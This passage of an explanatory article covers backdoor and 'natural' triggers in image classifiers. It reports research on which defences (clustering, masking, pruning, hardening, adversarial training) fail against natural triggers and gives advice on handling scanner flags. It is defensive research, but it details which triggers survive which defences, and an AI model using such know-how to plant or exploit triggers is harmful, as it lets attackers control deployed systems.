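Activation Clustering also had trouble detecting natural triggers. It splits the network's internal features for a set of images into two clusters and treats a clear separation as a sign that some of the images contain a trigger. Sets with natural triggers scored much like clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with natural triggers. This fits the explanation that natural triggers use ordinary features.

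PatchCleanser is designed to guarantee the correct answer even if an image contains a trigger. It covers each part of the image in turn with a black mask and checks whether the network's answers agree. If they don't, it adds a second mask. The hope is that some mask will hide the trigger. In the tests, it certified 0.20% of images with natural patches and none of those with the other three kinds of natural trigger.

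This failure is weak evidence about how natural and planted triggers differ. Tao and colleagues attribute it to triggers that cover a large area, since a mask big enough to hide them would also hide the object. A planted photo filter would cause the same problem. The explanation is also incomplete for patches, because some natural patches are as small as the one in VGG16.

Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then briefly retrains the network, provides better evidence. It can disable a planted trigger that has its own neurons, as in the BadNets traffic-sign network. A natural trigger that works through ordinary features uses neurons that are also active on clean images, so pruning leaves them in place.

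Tao and colleagues pruned clean CIFAR-10 networks, keeping the accuracy loss below 2%, and searched them for triggers again. Patch triggers worked as well as before. Triggers that altered the features of the whole picture were generally slightly weaker, and much weaker in one VGG19 network. Two newer repair methods, ANP and NAD, gave similar results.

### Hardening a network

Hardening targets the weakness directly. Tao and colleagues adapted a method called MOTH, which repeatedly searches for triggers that work on the current network and retrains the network to resist them. They hardened a network once against patches and once against triggers that alter the features of the whole picture, then searched for natural triggers of six types.

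| | Original network | Hardened against patches | Hardened against whole-picture triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch success | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic success | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware success | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite success | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter success | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
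| DFST success | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Hardening against patches made patch triggers far less effective and also helped against dynamic ones. This is evidence against the claim that natural triggers are inevitable, at least at their original strength. But the protection depends on the type of trigger used in training. The network hardened against patches was still vulnerable to DFST, which restyles the picture, and the one hardened against whole-picture triggers was still vulnerable to patches.

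The composite result is less alarming than it looks, because the network's answer may be reasonable when a trigger replaces half of the image. Tao and colleagues suggest that hardening removes low-level features the network has overfitted to, while composite triggers may not depend on them. If so, hardening may have nothing to correct in the composite case.

Hardening the network against patches lowered its accuracy by 2.03 percentage points. The error rate rose from 6.93% to 8.96%, so the network made about 29% more mistakes on ordinary images. Whether the hardening is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is.

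### Adversarial training as a remedy

Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Their results suggest that adversarial training, which developers already use, only partly removes natural triggers and causes a much larger loss of accuracy.

An ordinarily trained network of the same design had an accuracy of 75.80%. With the strongest adversarial training, no patch within the size limit worked well enough, but accuracy fell to 56.13%. At a much weaker setting, whole-picture triggers worked only 20% of the time, and accuracy was 70.43%. Training at higher strengths didn't reliably lower the success rate, since a whole-picture trigger worked 60% of the time on another network trained at three times that strength.

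Adversarial training prepares a network for small input changes, while hardening trains it on the triggers themselves. Hardening looks like the better option, although the two methods were tested on different networks, so their drawbacks can't be compared directly. Strong adversarial training may also make scanning less reliable, since it was associated with misjudged clean networks in some TrojAI rounds.

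### Repairing planted and natural triggers

Liu and colleagues expected planted triggers to be easier to repair than natural ones, because removing a planted trigger doesn't require removing anything the network has learned about genuine pictures. Their small CIFAR-10 experiment supports this, since repairing planted triggers enlarged them more and reduced accuracy less than repairing natural ones. Results for individual pairs of classes show that a repair can be incomplete.

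In one tampered network, the planted trigger made the network classify cars as aeroplanes with a mask of size 21. After the repair, the smallest mask that worked was 106, above the average for all pairs of classes. In a clean network, a natural trigger made the network classify cats as dogs with a mask of size 24. The same repair raised this to only 59, still one of the smallest in the network.

A mask of size 21 also made the tampered network classify ships as aeroplanes, although the attacker had targeted only cars. After the repair, this change needed a mask of 50, the smallest for any pair of classes. Planting the first trigger may have made aeroplanes an easier target, but the same change needed a mask of only 29 in the clean network, so the weakness is probably partly natural. A repair can therefore deal with the attacker's trigger and still leave an easier way to control the network.

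Liu and colleagues present this experiment as an initial insight. Mask size may not measure repair well when triggers are large or complex.

### What to do about a flag

The user should first try the recovered pattern on pictures that the scanner didn't use. If it fails, the pattern isn't a working trigger, although the network could still contain one that the scanner missed. If it works, the user should look at the pictures with the pattern added and decide whether a person's answer would change too.

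Rejecting the network makes most sense if there is evidence of tampering. Reese and colleagues report that no current method is guaranteed to remove a planted trigger completely. It helps to know who trained the network, on what data, and whether the file matches the one the maker released. A test such as EX-RAY also helps, although most alarms may still be false if tampering is rare. Good records can't rule out tampering, because even a network trained in-house may have learned from web data that nobody could check completely.

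The user can also try the pattern on a network that someone else trained on the same data. If it works there too, tampering with the suspect network's weights is a less likely explanation, though someone could have altered the shared data. If it fails, the user learns less, because some natural triggers don't carry over to other networks.

If the user is worried only about control, rejecting the network may achieve little, because its replacement will probably have natural triggers too. The user would need to run the same search on both networks to show that the replacement is harder to manipulate.

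Repair is more attractive in that case. Reese and colleagues warn that repairing an untampered network reduces its accuracy "for no reason". That is true if the only aim is to remove a planted trigger, but hardening can also make a clean network harder for an attacker to control. The user should measure the loss of accuracy and then search again for several types of trigger, because checking only the old pattern could miss others that remain.

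Whether to restrict the network's use depends on what an attacker can access. A natural trigger is a small risk in a network that sorts a company's own archive, but a much larger one in a network that decides whom to let into a building. Keeping the weights private makes a natural trigger harder to find, but it doesn't stop an attacker who planted a trigger and already knows it. It also gives limited protection against the use of natural triggers if the training data are public, because an attacker can train a similar network and search it instead.

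Liu and colleagues suggest that users of a network with natural triggers should have a way to tolerate its mistakes. For example, a person could check any answer in a class that the scanner found easy to reach. An automatic filter such as STRIP would be a poor substitute because it let so many natural triggers through.

They also propose that makers publish measures of how similar a network's classes are, so that users know where natural triggers are likely. A table of the smallest working mask for each pair of classes would do this. The table would help attackers a little, but anyone with the weights could compute it anyway. It could also help the maker improve the network. A small trigger between cats and dogs may reflect a real resemblance, but a small trigger between two classes that look nothing alike suggests that the training pictures are biased, in which case better data might remove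 it.
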